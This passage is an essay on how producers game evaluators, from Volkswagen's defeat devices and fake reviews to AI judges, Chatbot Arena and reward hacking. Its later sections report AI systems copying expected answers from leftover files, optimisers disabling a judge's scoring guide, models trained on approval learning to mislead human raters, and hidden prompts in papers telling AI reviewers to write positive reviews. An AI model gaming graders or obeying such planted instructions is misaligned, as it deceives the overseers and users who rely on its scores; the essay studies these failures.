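A producer who can tell when the evaluator is measuring can perform well only then, without tampering with the results. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing what the law calls a defeat device in its diesel cars. The software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and the time since the engine had started. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen soon admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

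The laboratories measured correctly, because the cars were clean during the test, but did not measure what the cars did afterwards. More accurate laboratory instruments would not have helped, but a cheap portable device on an ordinary road could have exposed the difference.

Carmakers can get some of the same benefit without secret software and largely within the rules. Europe's official fuel consumption figures used to come from a test in which a professional driver took a car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers. The carmakers paid the laboratories. Carmakers could remove optional equipment to make the test car lighter, tape over the gaps between its panels, take off the side mirrors and pump up the tyres. They could also tune the engine to run especially well at the speeds in the test.

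Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, measured the effect with records from a Dutch fuel-card company. The company recorded the amount of fuel and the odometer reading each time a driver filled up. From 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers, they calculated how much fuel each type of car used on the road and compared it with the official figure.

For years, little depended on the official figure. Then in 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each maker's new cars, calculated from the same test. Several countries also began to tie car taxes to the test results. If the makers had changed nothing, they would have paid an average of €1,250 per car in fines under the EU rule.

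The oldest car models in the data used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the test, and models released in 2014 used almost 55% more. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for 2006 models to less than 4 for 2014 models, but real consumption was still about 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that around 65% of the improvement in the official figures after the policy began was false.

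They did not observe the tests, so they had to infer gaming from the widening gap. The drivers in their data used company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could explain a gap, but not why it grew so fast. The gap still rose by 34 to 46 percentage points under different adjustments for the type of car, its age, weather, traffic and errors in odometer readings. It rose at every large carmaker they examined, which suggests that the cause was the incentives all the firms faced rather than dishonest management at one or two of them.

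Car buyers seem to have lost from this, because they thought they were buying economical cars and then spent more on fuel than they expected. Reynaert and Sallee agree that false ratings lead people to choose the wrong car. In a market without emission rules, buyers also lose because a maker can charge more for a car that seems cheap to run.

Emission rules reverse the effect on prices. To meet the limit honestly, a maker must fit costly technology or push customers towards cars they like less. Gaming saves the maker some of that cost, and some of the saving reaches buyers as lower prices. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations of the European market, this gain was about ten times as large as the loss from choosing the wrong car. Buyers as a group were better off even when they fully believed the false ratings.

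The losers were the people the rule was supposed to protect from carbon emissions. Assuming that each tonne emitted costs society $40, Reynaert and Sallee valued the gap between the apparent and real reductions at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014. Buyers and regulators had relied on the same number for different purposes, and gaming it undermined the regulators' purpose much more. In the simulations, introducing the rule roughly tripled what a single firm could gain by gaming when all its competitors were honest, which suggests how a rule like this spreads gaming.

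### Buying the signal

On a shopping site, the evaluators are customers, whose ratings the site averages. A seller who cannot change their opinions can recruit reviewers to add more ratings. The thousands of social media groups where this happens would be hard for a researcher to count, but sellers have to advertise for reviewers somewhere, so anyone who can get into those groups can observe the trade.

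*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied large private Facebook groups where sellers recruited people to review their products on Amazon. The sellers paid recruits to buy the products and praise them. Because the recruits had bought the products, they looked like ordinary customers in Amazon's records.

Fake reviews should work best for new products, and only for a while unless the seller keeps buying them. Suppose a product has 20 honest reviews averaging 3 stars. Ten purchased 5-star reviews raise the average to 3.7. If the seller then stops and 20 more honest reviews average 3 stars, the rating falls to 3.4, and it keeps falling as more arrive. A product with 2,000 honest reviews would need 1,000 fake ones to get the same initial increase.

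According to *How Fake Customer Reviews Do and Don't Work*, an article by the researchers carried by the American Association for Physician Leadership, undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, joined the groups and recorded which products sellers were promoting and when they started and stopped, while the researchers tracked the same products on Amazon. The researchers estimated that as many as 4.5 million sellers had used the groups in a single year. Many kinds of sellers bought fake reviews, including some whose products already had many reviews and high ratings. Ratings rose when the recruiting began, but the increase did not last long.

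Sales might also rise at that moment because the seller had cut the price or bought advertisements. To separate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy, during which the site deleted unusually large numbers of reviews. They compared similar products around that time and found that manipulated ratings had a large effect on sales.

None of this proves that customers were harmed. Few people buy a new product that has no ratings, so even a good one struggles to get any. If its maker pays for a few reviews to get started, they work rather like advertising, and the buyers who follow them are happy with what they get. But a seller can also use paid reviews to deceive people into buying a bad product. Once the seller stops paying, reviews from real customers should show whether the product is good.

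*Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023) reports that ratings then fell and the share of one-star reviews rose significantly, especially for new products. It concludes that most sellers who manipulated their ratings had low-quality products. This fits Frankel and Kartik's suspicion that online sellers who are good at gaming may be worse than average at making things. The evidence of harm was clearest for new products, even though their sellers had the strongest innocent reason to buy reviews.

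### Telling half the truth

A producer can also mislead an evaluator without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to mention. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives a numerical example of why this benefits the producer. The version below uses the paper's probabilities and adds a story about trams to make them easier to follow.

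The council wants to know whether its new tram line would cut traffic by a tenth, and initially puts the chance at 0.1. The consultant knows of a similar city where a tram line did that. If he tells the council, it will raise its estimate to 0.4. He also knows that the other city doubled its parking charges in the same year. If he mentions that as well, the council will lower its estimate to 0.2.

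To put a value on these facts, suppose the council has to state a probability *x* that traffic will fall by a tenth. It scores ln *x* if traffic does and ln(1 − *x*) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best possible score is zero, and confident mistakes score far below that. The council does best on average by stating the probability it believes.

A council that has heard only about the other city's success will believe that the news has improved its expected score by

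0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.31

The chances in this sum are the council's own, and they are too optimistic. Anyone who also knows about the parking charges would put the chance of success at 0.2 and that of failure at 0.8, and would judge the same forecast of 0.4 like this:

0.2 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.05

The table gives the results for each case. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh state the gain only for the case where the event happens, so these averages are calculated from their probabilities.

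| What the council hears | Probability it states | Gain it expects | Gain as judged with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| The tram's success | 0.4 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| The success and the parking charges | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If the council pays for information by how useful it seems after the council has read it, the consultant earns seven times as much for the half-truth as for the full account. Yet the half-truth leaves the council slightly worse off than hearing nothing would, while the full account leaves it slightly better off. A reviewer who checked every sentence of the half-truth would find no mistakes, because the other city exists and its traffic did fall.

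Reading the report before deciding what to pay does not help the council here. Inspection protects well against a seller who offers nothing of value, but readers can only judge a fact in light of what else they know. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh worry about AI models as well as human sellers, since people who rate a model's answers may know less about the subject than the model does. They propose a market in which others can profit by supplying the missing context.

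### When does silence give the producer away?

A suspicious council might ask why the consultant said nothing about parking. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that such suspicion can be enough to force full disclosure.

Suppose five restaurants have hygiene certificates with one, two, three, four and five stars. Each can display its certificate or hide it, but can't forge one. If all five hid their certificates, diners would assume that each had the average of three stars, so the restaurants with four and five stars would do better to show theirs. The remaining three would then average two stars, so the one with three stars would show its certificate too. That would leave two restaurants with an average of one and a half, giving the one with two stars a reason to do the same. Only the one-star restaurant would be left, so diners can assume that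 a restaurant that doesn't display its certificate has one star.

Economists call this unravelling. The best cars also left first in Akerlof's used-car market, but here buyers learn what they want to know from the departures.

The argument also works for the tram report. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's example, if parking charges in the other city had not gone up, the new line's chance of success would be 0.5. A consultant who knew that would say so, because the council would then value his report at 0.51 instead of 0.31. So if he has looked into parking and says nothing, the charges must have gone up. The council should put the chance at 0.2, just as it would if he had told it, so he gains nothing by staying silent.

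This works only if the council is sure that he looked. Suppose there is only an even chance that he did. In the example, before he says anything about parking, the charges are twice as likely to have stayed the same as to have gone up. If he is silent, it is then three times as likely that he never checked as that he is hiding an increase, so the council should lower its estimate only from 0.4 to 0.35. Silence protects a consultant who checked and found bad news, because the council can't distinguish him from colleagues who never checked.

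The argument fails altogether if it never occurs to the council that parking matters, because the council then won't notice that the consultant has left it out. In the same way, a diner who has never heard of hygiene certificates won't notice that a restaurant has none in its window. The consultant understands trams much better than the council does, so his silence is least likely to make it suspicious on the subjects where it most needs his help.

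The same limit applies to general questions. If the council asks about parking, the consultant must answer, lie or refuse, and the council learns something from any of these responses. If it asks whether there is anything else it should know, he can mention something harmless. Some customers therefore ask standard questions that experts have drawn up from earlier failures, as house buyers do when they ask about damp and subsidence. These questions only protect them from the kinds of omission that have already harmed other people.

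### Which measures do producers want to reveal?

Producers often know a better way to measure their work than the evaluator does, and they sometimes benefit from sharing it. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models when they do. In the model, a client offers a price for each job, and a contractor accepts the jobs that would cost him less than that price. The contractor knows of a measure related to the cost, such as the distance a driver has to travel. The client can check any measure it knows about, but it has never thought of this one, so it can't infer anything from the contractor's silence.

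The contractor must also decide whether to tell the client about the measure before he knows what any particular job will cost. Once he has told the client, the client will see it for every job, so the contractor cannot report it only when it favours him, as the tram consultant can with his facts.

The result depends on which jobs the measure picks out. Suppose each job is worth $1,500 to the client and costs the contractor between $0 and $1,000, with all costs in that range equally common. If the client knows only this, its best offer is $750 for every job. The contractor accepts three quarters of the jobs and makes an average of $281 per job offered.

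Suppose he now reveals a measure that identifies the jobs that cost more than $800. The client will raise its offer for those to $1,000, since they are worth doing and he would otherwise refuse them, and will keep paying $750 for the rest. His average profit rises to $301. If he instead reveals a measure that identifies the jobs that cost less than $200, the client will pay only $200 for those and $850 for the others. The higher offer doesn't make up for the loss, and his average profit falls to $231. He will therefore reveal the first measure and hide the second, although the client would benefit from both.

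Wang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds more generally, under certain conditions on the spread of costs and on the job's value to the client. They give the example of a university that depends on government money. It will be glad to report how many students from poor families it admits, because those students cost more to support. It will be less eager to report how much it expects from private donors, because that would suggest it could manage with a smaller grant.

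The surgeons in New York had similar interests, though they were competing for a good rating rather than bargaining over a price. A surgeon who operated on severe diabetics would have wanted the state to record how severe the disease was, while one who took only mild cases would have preferred that it didn't. An evaluator that asks producers what its measures leave out should therefore expect to hear a lot about what makes their work difficult, and will probably have to ask someone else what makes it easy.

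Wang and colleagues checked whether the same pattern would appear in more realistic data, using a week of Uber and Lyft prices from Boston in 2018. They imagined a new company that wanted to win drivers away from Lyft but had not thought of setting fares by distance. Drivers would gain by telling the company to use distance. If the company could learn only whether a ride was shorter than some cutoff, drivers would want to reveal this for a high cutoff but hide it for a very low one, which picks out the cheapest rides. The exercise is only an illustration, since all real ride-hailing companies know that distance matters.

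For some cutoffs in between, the drivers would do best to reveal the measure with random errors added, so that the company could only partly trust it. This can benefit both sides. In some versions of the model, a contractor who had to choose between full disclosure and silence would stay silent, but he would share the measure if he could add errors to it. He then keeps part of his advantage on the cheap jobs, and the client learns something it would never have known to ask about.

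## What happens when the evaluator is an AI model or a public leaderboard?

Producers can often get a score from an AI judge, a language model used as an evaluator, in seconds and for almost nothing. A European carmaker, by contrast, had to pay a laboratory for each test, and a New York surgeon had to wait for the state to publish his death rate. If the tram council's reviewer were a model that anyone could use, the consultant could have it score fifty drafts in a morning and submit the one that scored highest.

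Submitting many drafts to an AI judge helps a consultant even if he doesn't know the judge's weaknesses. Suppose the judge wrongly passes one unsound draft in twenty, at random. A consultant who submits one unsound draft has a 5% chance of getting it through, while one who submits fifty has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. Human reviewers make mistakes too, but he would have to pay for fifty readings, and a reviewer who saw the same report for the tenth time would become suspicious.

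An AI judge's errors also tend to repeat. If a phrase leads the model to overrate one report, it will probably overrate the next report that uses the phrase, and so will every copy of the model at other councils. A consultant who finds such a phrase can keep using it until somebody changes the judge or adds different judges.

### Do people work differently for an AI judge?

Price is a large part of the appeal of AI evaluators. For an experiment described in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) needed grades for about 4,000 picture captions. ChatGPT graded them all for $11.67, plus a day of programming. Three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480.

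The captions came from 208 online workers in the United States, who each described 20 photographs of everyday scenes. About half knew that ChatGPT would judge their captions, and the rest knew that a person would. Neither group knew about the other. The instructions asked for captions that were interesting, effortful and accurate, and a caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its picture. Since the bonus depended on rank, nobody could gain from a lenient evaluator.

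Both ChatGPT and the students then graded every caption out of 9, whichever evaluator the worker had expected.

| Average per caption | Worker expected ChatGPT | Worker expected a person |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 251 | 229 |
| Time in seconds | 85 | 94 |
| Share with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| ChatGPT's grade | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Students' grade | 5.07 | 4.97 |

The workers who expected ChatGPT to evaluate their work wrote more in less time and pasted in text about twice as often, which suggests they used outside tools more. ChatGPT graded their work lower than the other group's, but the students graded it slightly higher.

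Length accounts for much of this disagreement. The students gave about one extra point for every 100 characters, so 22 more characters added about 0.22 points, which is more than the 0.10 by which they preferred the first group. Among captions of equal length, both ChatGPT and the students gave lower grades to workers who expected ChatGPT, by 12 to 21% of a standard deviation depending on the measure.

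Whether these workers did worse work depends on how much the extra length was worth. If longer captions are better because they contain more detail, comparing only captions of equal length ignores part of what the workers achieved. The evidence of lower quality is also weaker in the students' grades, which did not differ significantly between the groups of workers when Almog and colleagues analyzed captions with and without pasted text separately. Pasting doesn't explain the lower quality, since the students gave pasted captions higher grades.

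The difference may arise because people care more about pleasing a person. Workers rated how happy a high score from their evaluator made them, apart from the money. Those with a human evaluator averaged 4.41 out of 5, and the others averaged 4.09. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder would need a larger bonus to neglect his joinery if he took pride in it, and an AI judge may remove some of that pride.

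The workers who expected a person may have kept their captions short because they thought people like concise writing. If so, they guessed wrong, because the students rewarded length more than ChatGPT did. A producer who can query the judge can test what it rewards instead of guessing.

### When a program searches for a high score

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, ran an ordinary search program against an AI judge. A language model wrote eight solutions to a small programming task, an evaluator scored them, and the model used the best two as the starting point for eight more. Twelve rounds produced 96 solutions. Half of each score came from tests visible to the search, and half came from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, set up as a popular evaluation package's documentation recommends. Gozel also ran hidden tests, whose results never reached the search,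 to find out which solutions were correct.

One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch, such as 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. The winning program also merged 1 to 2 with 3 to 4, which do neither, and none of the visible tests exposed the mistake. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 solutions scored highly but failed the hidden tests. In its written explanation, the judge quoted the faulty line, correctly described what the line did, and gave it as a reason for full marks.

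The search ended up deceiving the judge, without anyone asking for that, because it kept whatever scored well. The council selected consultants in a similar way when it rehired those with the longest bibliographies.

One defence is for the judge to solve the task before it sees any candidate answer, then accept only candidates that match its own. Gozel calls this commit-first judging and cites an earlier study in which a judge that reasoned step by step with the candidate in view accepted 72% of wrong answers, while one that committed first accepted about 1%. Yet when Gozel checked eight widely used evaluation packages, none of the 24 relevant default set-ups used this defence, and nine had the judge reason step by step with the candidate in view.

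With commit-first judging on the interval task, no solution in either run scored highly while failing the hidden tests. On a second task, reading durations written as text, the number of faulty solutions with high scores rose from 37 and 41 in the two ordinary runs to 50 and 75 with commit-first judging. The judge's own program wrongly accepted badly written durations, so a solution could score well by making the same mistake. One run recovered and ended with solutions that were 96% correct on the hidden tests. The other ended at 67%, the same as the judge's own answer, while the evaluator gave an average score of 0.99.

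These results come from a small experiment with only four tasks. On the other two, the model wrote correct programs from the start, so there was nothing to game. Gozel had also set a rule in advance for which tasks to include, and it would have excluded all four. The success on the interval task may have been partly luck, because the same judge solved that task only once in three attempts in a separate trial. If the judge had committed to one of its wrong answers, the defence could have failed there too.

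The separate trial did suggest checking whether the judge can do the task before relying on it. A smaller, cheaper model solved the interval task three times out of three. When it judged in the ordinary set-up, only 4 of 96 solutions scored highly but failed the hidden tests. Neither model ever solved the duration task. The trial cost pennies, but it requires tasks whose answers somebody can check. The tram council couldn't use commit-first judging, because there is no single correct report to compare with the consultant's.

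### Failures in working systems

Similar failures occur outside experiments. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems that reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and rated computer code. An optimiser, itself a language model, repeatedly rewrote each system's instructions and kept the version that scored best.

In one compliance task, an AI judge compared the system's reasons for flagging a clause with a human reviewer's. The optimiser had the system wrap every reason in stock phrases that happened to raise the judge's scores. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding faulty clauses.

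Other failures had little to do with the judge's taste. Some systems found the expected answers in files left over from earlier tests and copied them. One scored 100% on 47 contract cases this way, but passed only 68.1% when it couldn't reach the files. The perfect score revealed the copying, because one expected answer mistakenly treated a full stop as a serious violation of the contract, and no honest reviewer would have given that answer.

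In another case, the optimiser replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable ratings, and the surrounding software filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. The reference ratings were closer to 3 than to the 4s and 5s the judge had been giving, so its measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the damaged version won. Elsewhere, a data error had marked a bad contract as acceptable, and the optimiser deleted correct rules about tax clauses because they made the system disagree with the false label.

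These last three failures came from exposed answers, carelessly written software and a wrong label, so a more capable AI judge would not have prevented them. Wahi therefore recommends letting fixed, mechanical checks overrule the judge.

Wahi also reports that rewriting a judge's scoring guide four times did not improve its ratings of code, but requiring it to give reasons before its score did. That change raised exact matches with the reference ratings from 23 to 28 of 54 codebases. This is weak evidence, because the gain was only five codebases in a single run, and another model had produced 39 of the 54 reference ratings. The failures Wahi reports are easier to believe, because each needed to happen only once, but they come from private systems that nobody else can inspect.

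Much cruder tricks worked in 2024. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant answer to every question. It achieved a win rate of 86.5%, after a correction for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers. Somebody had to design the null model's answer to exploit the judge, and any human reader would have seen that it was useless. The failures of 2026 are harder to notice because the answers are relevant, the programs pass their visible tests, and the search finds the judge's weaknesses without anyone looking for them.

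### Instructions to AI reviewers

Scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to review the papers they receive. Some reviewers give the job to a chatbot, often against the rules, and some authors have responded by hiding instructions to the chatbot in their papers. In July 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 papers on the preprint server arXiv with instructions that a language model would read but a human would not see. Ten papers included instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

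This is closer to tampering than to ordinary gaming, since the instructions interfere with the review without changing the research. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers. Lin replies that a real trap would ask for something harmless that revealed AI use, whereas all of these instructions favoured the authors. Many were nearly identical, so some authors may have copied them without much thought.

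The effect of hidden instructions depends on how the reviewer uses the chatbot. Lin cites research in which they raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own trial they made no difference when the reviewer asked specifically for criticism.

The count of 18 papers is a minimum, because authors could have removed the instructions before posting their work. Lin found none in published, peer-reviewed papers at the time. By November 2026 the instructions had appeared in such papers too, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026). The publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a paper that contained phrases such as "immediately write a positive review", according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

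The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found a handful of such papers among those it had accepted for 2025. In ICML's *Publication Ethics*, the organisers called the practice misconduct, even though reviewers were not supposed to use AI. They compared it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to take one. They let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away. The stricter rules for 2026, in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, allow them to reject every submission by an author of such a paper, even if some of the paper's authors did not know about the instructions.

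That year the organisers also used hidden instructions, to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain that each paper contained a hidden request to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole conference at 1 in 10,000. They flagged 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews, and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers.

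The method catches only careless reviewers, because anyone who rewrites the chatbot's text or notices the request will escape. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that in an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of respondents who had been barred from using AI admitted to using it. The two figures are not directly comparable, since many of these reviewers may have used a chatbot without copying its text, but the gap suggests that the method missed a lot of AI use.

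The conference had also randomly assigned some reviewers to a rule that forbade AI or one that allowed limited help from it. The rule had almost no effect on scores or decisions, although reviews were 5.5 to 7% longer where AI was allowed. Many reviewers in both groups broke the rules, so this comparison is weak evidence of how AI-written reviews affect decisions.

Traps of this kind also have drawbacks. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes objections to a similar scheme at NeurIPS, another large AI conference. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden instructions. He changed his mind when he found them in a second paper. He also objected that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the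 effort at ICML, said that researchers there overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot.

Rules against hidden text don't stop authors from gaming an AI reviewer with visible text. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, used software to reword papers' abstracts without changing their scientific content. The most effective version raised the average rating from one AI reviewer by 1.31 points out of 10 and from another by 0.88. It took about five minutes and $1 per paper, and it didn't require knowing which model would do the review. Scores for soundness and significance also rose. Gal measured how AI reviewers reacted, so it is uncertain how many editors would change their decisions. Editors would struggle to ban the technique because it looks like ordinary editing.

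### Chatbot Arena

Public leaderboards also let producers test many versions, even when people do the judging. On Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests. With an 11-point lead, it should win about 52%.

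Willison notes that voters tend to favor answers with bulleted lists or of a particular length, for reasons that may have little to do with the quality of the model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million contests on Chatbot Arena and found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025. Google tested ten, and no academic laboratory tested any.

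Picking the best of many scores raises a model's reported score partly through luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error, so the test did not show that the site had measured either copy badly. That is true, but a company that publishes the best of many scores benefits from this kind of error. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, as the copies' scores did, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

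The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper gives two inconsistent figures from their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants and one of about 50 points from testing twenty. LMArena objected that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It promised that if a company tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

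New votes correct for luck but not for voters' tastes. If a company chooses the variant whose style voters like best, later voters will probably like it too, and the score will stay high even if the model is no more useful. LMArena sees this selection as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. It would be a benefit if voters noticed everything users care about.

The organisers also denied favouring large companies. They said that any developer could test models privately and that this policy had been public since March 2024. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, because the organisers ran the site and several of the paper's co-writers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on it.

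Companies whose models appeared often also collected more of the visitors' questions, which they could use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. Past questions are useful because some come up again. Visitors repeated about 7% of the questions from December 2024 word for word in January.

To measure how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of it. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions taken from the site. An AI judge, instead of human voters, compared each copy's answers with those of a Llama model.

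| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's most quoted figure, a gain of "up to 112%", is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some accounts have misread it as a gain in Chatbot Arena scores. Reiter, for example, writes in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* that the extra data can double Arena scores. A model that doubled its score from 1,050 to 2,100 would beat its former self more than 99% of the time.

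LMArena objected that an AI-judged test with fixed questions cannot show what would happen on the live site. Singh and colleagues had chosen the test because its results had a 98.6% correlation with the site's rankings. But a correlation among existing models may not hold once developers train for the test (Goodhart's law). The experiment shows that a large gain on one test need not bring any gain on another, but it doesn't prove that the model got worse at anything important. The model's MMLU score fell only slightly, and training on questions that people really ask may make it more useful to them.

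### Training a model to win over an audience

Sales and votes are also scores, and a developer can train a model to raise them by testing its messages on simulated customers and voters. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small models, Qwen and Llama, which wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for politicians and social media posts about news stories. The model being trained wrote competing versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, played by another AI model, said which they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions and, in one version of the method, on the audience's comments.

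The simulated people read the messages but not the product descriptions, biographies or news stories behind them, so they could not check the facts. A separate AI model checked them. The table shows the results for the version that used comments. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than the original.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Messages with false claims, before | After |
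|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even when the instructions told the models to be truthful. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, an increase of 188.6% and El and Zou's most striking figure. Llama's posts, by contrast, became more popular and contained fewer falsehoods.

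False claims explain little of the competitive success that El and Zou link to dishonesty. Llama's share of misleading sales pitches rose by about a third of a percentage point, while its win rate rose by almost six points. Even if every additional false post by Qwen had won its contest, those posts would account for only about a fifth of its gain on social media. Most of the improvement must have come from other changes in the writing. When El and Zou showed human readers 925 pairs of product descriptions, the readers also favored the trained Llama's version, choosing it 56.2% of the time.

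The false claims affect the people who believe them more than they affect the win rate. If a company published a million posts, a rise like Qwen's would mean that about 31,000 more of them contained false claims, and readers who saw only the posts could not tell which ones.

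## Do AI models learn to please their graders?

The simulated audience in El and Zou's experiment served as a grader, an evaluator whose scores developers use to train or test an AI model. Human raters, AI judges and automatic tests that check whether a program works can all be graders. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If gaming the grader earns scores as high as good work does, training makes both more likely.

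Suppose a model writes programs and a grader runs a few tests on each one. In 98% of its attempts the model tries to solve the problem, and 60% of those attempts succeed and pass. In the other 2% it takes a shortcut, writing code that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. Shortcuts pass 90% of the time but solve nothing. After each round, the developer trains the model on the attempts that passed, so each kind of attempt becomes as common in the next round as it was among the passes. The odds of a shortcut then rise by half in every round, because 90% is one and a half times 60%. Shortcuts make up 54% of attempts after ten rounds and more than 98% after twenty. By then, the pass rate has risen from 61% to almost 90%, while the share of problems the model solves has fallen from 59% to less than 1%.

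Real training is less likely to reinforce shortcuts than this example suggests, because honest attempts also improve with practice and the grader can't reward a shortcut the model never tries. But the example doesn't depend on the model intending anything, just as the council's rehiring of consultants with long bibliographies didn't depend on the consultants' intent.

Reward hacking is when a model exploits a flaw in its task or grader to score well without doing what its developers intended. A model that does this may have learned a specific habit, such as printing expected answers, or it may have learned more generally to work out what its grader rewards and do that. This general tendency, called reward-seeking, would carry over to graders the model never encountered in training.

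### Rising scores and falling quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of selecting answers too heavily by a reward model's scores. Having people judge every answer a model writes in training would cost too much, so developers collect a sample of human judgements and train a reward model to imitate them. To have a true score for every answer, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and selected answers by the smaller models' scores.

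Both scores rose at first. With more selection, the imitation's score went on rising while the true score levelled off and then fell. When the researchers simply picked the best of *n* answers, the gain in true quality followed the curve

gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would otherwise have written. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For the best of *n* answers, that divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. α is the initial benefit of selection, and β is the rate at which the imitation's errors reduce that benefit as *d* grows. Quality peaks when *d* = α/(2β).

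With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, picking the best of 10 answers improves quality by 0.83, the best of 150 by 1.00, and the best of 10,000 by 0.81. Choosing from 10,000 answers gives a slightly worse result than choosing from ten, even though it takes a thousand times as much computation. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with ln *d* in place of the *d* inside the brackets. Larger reward models did better, but the true score still diverged from the imitation's.

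Since the standard of truth was itself a model, this experiment measured only the errors that imitation adds. Human raters have blind spots too, and a perfect imitation would reproduce them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied that problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts, or its solutions to programming problems, and compared the model before and after training for human approval.

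Training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programs. When the trained model answered reading questions wrongly, it cherry-picked or invented evidence and argued more consistently. Its faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the simple tests that a person would try. Nobody had instructed the model to do any of this. People with a whole day to check might have been misled less often, but chatbot users rarely spend that long.

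### Reasoning about graders

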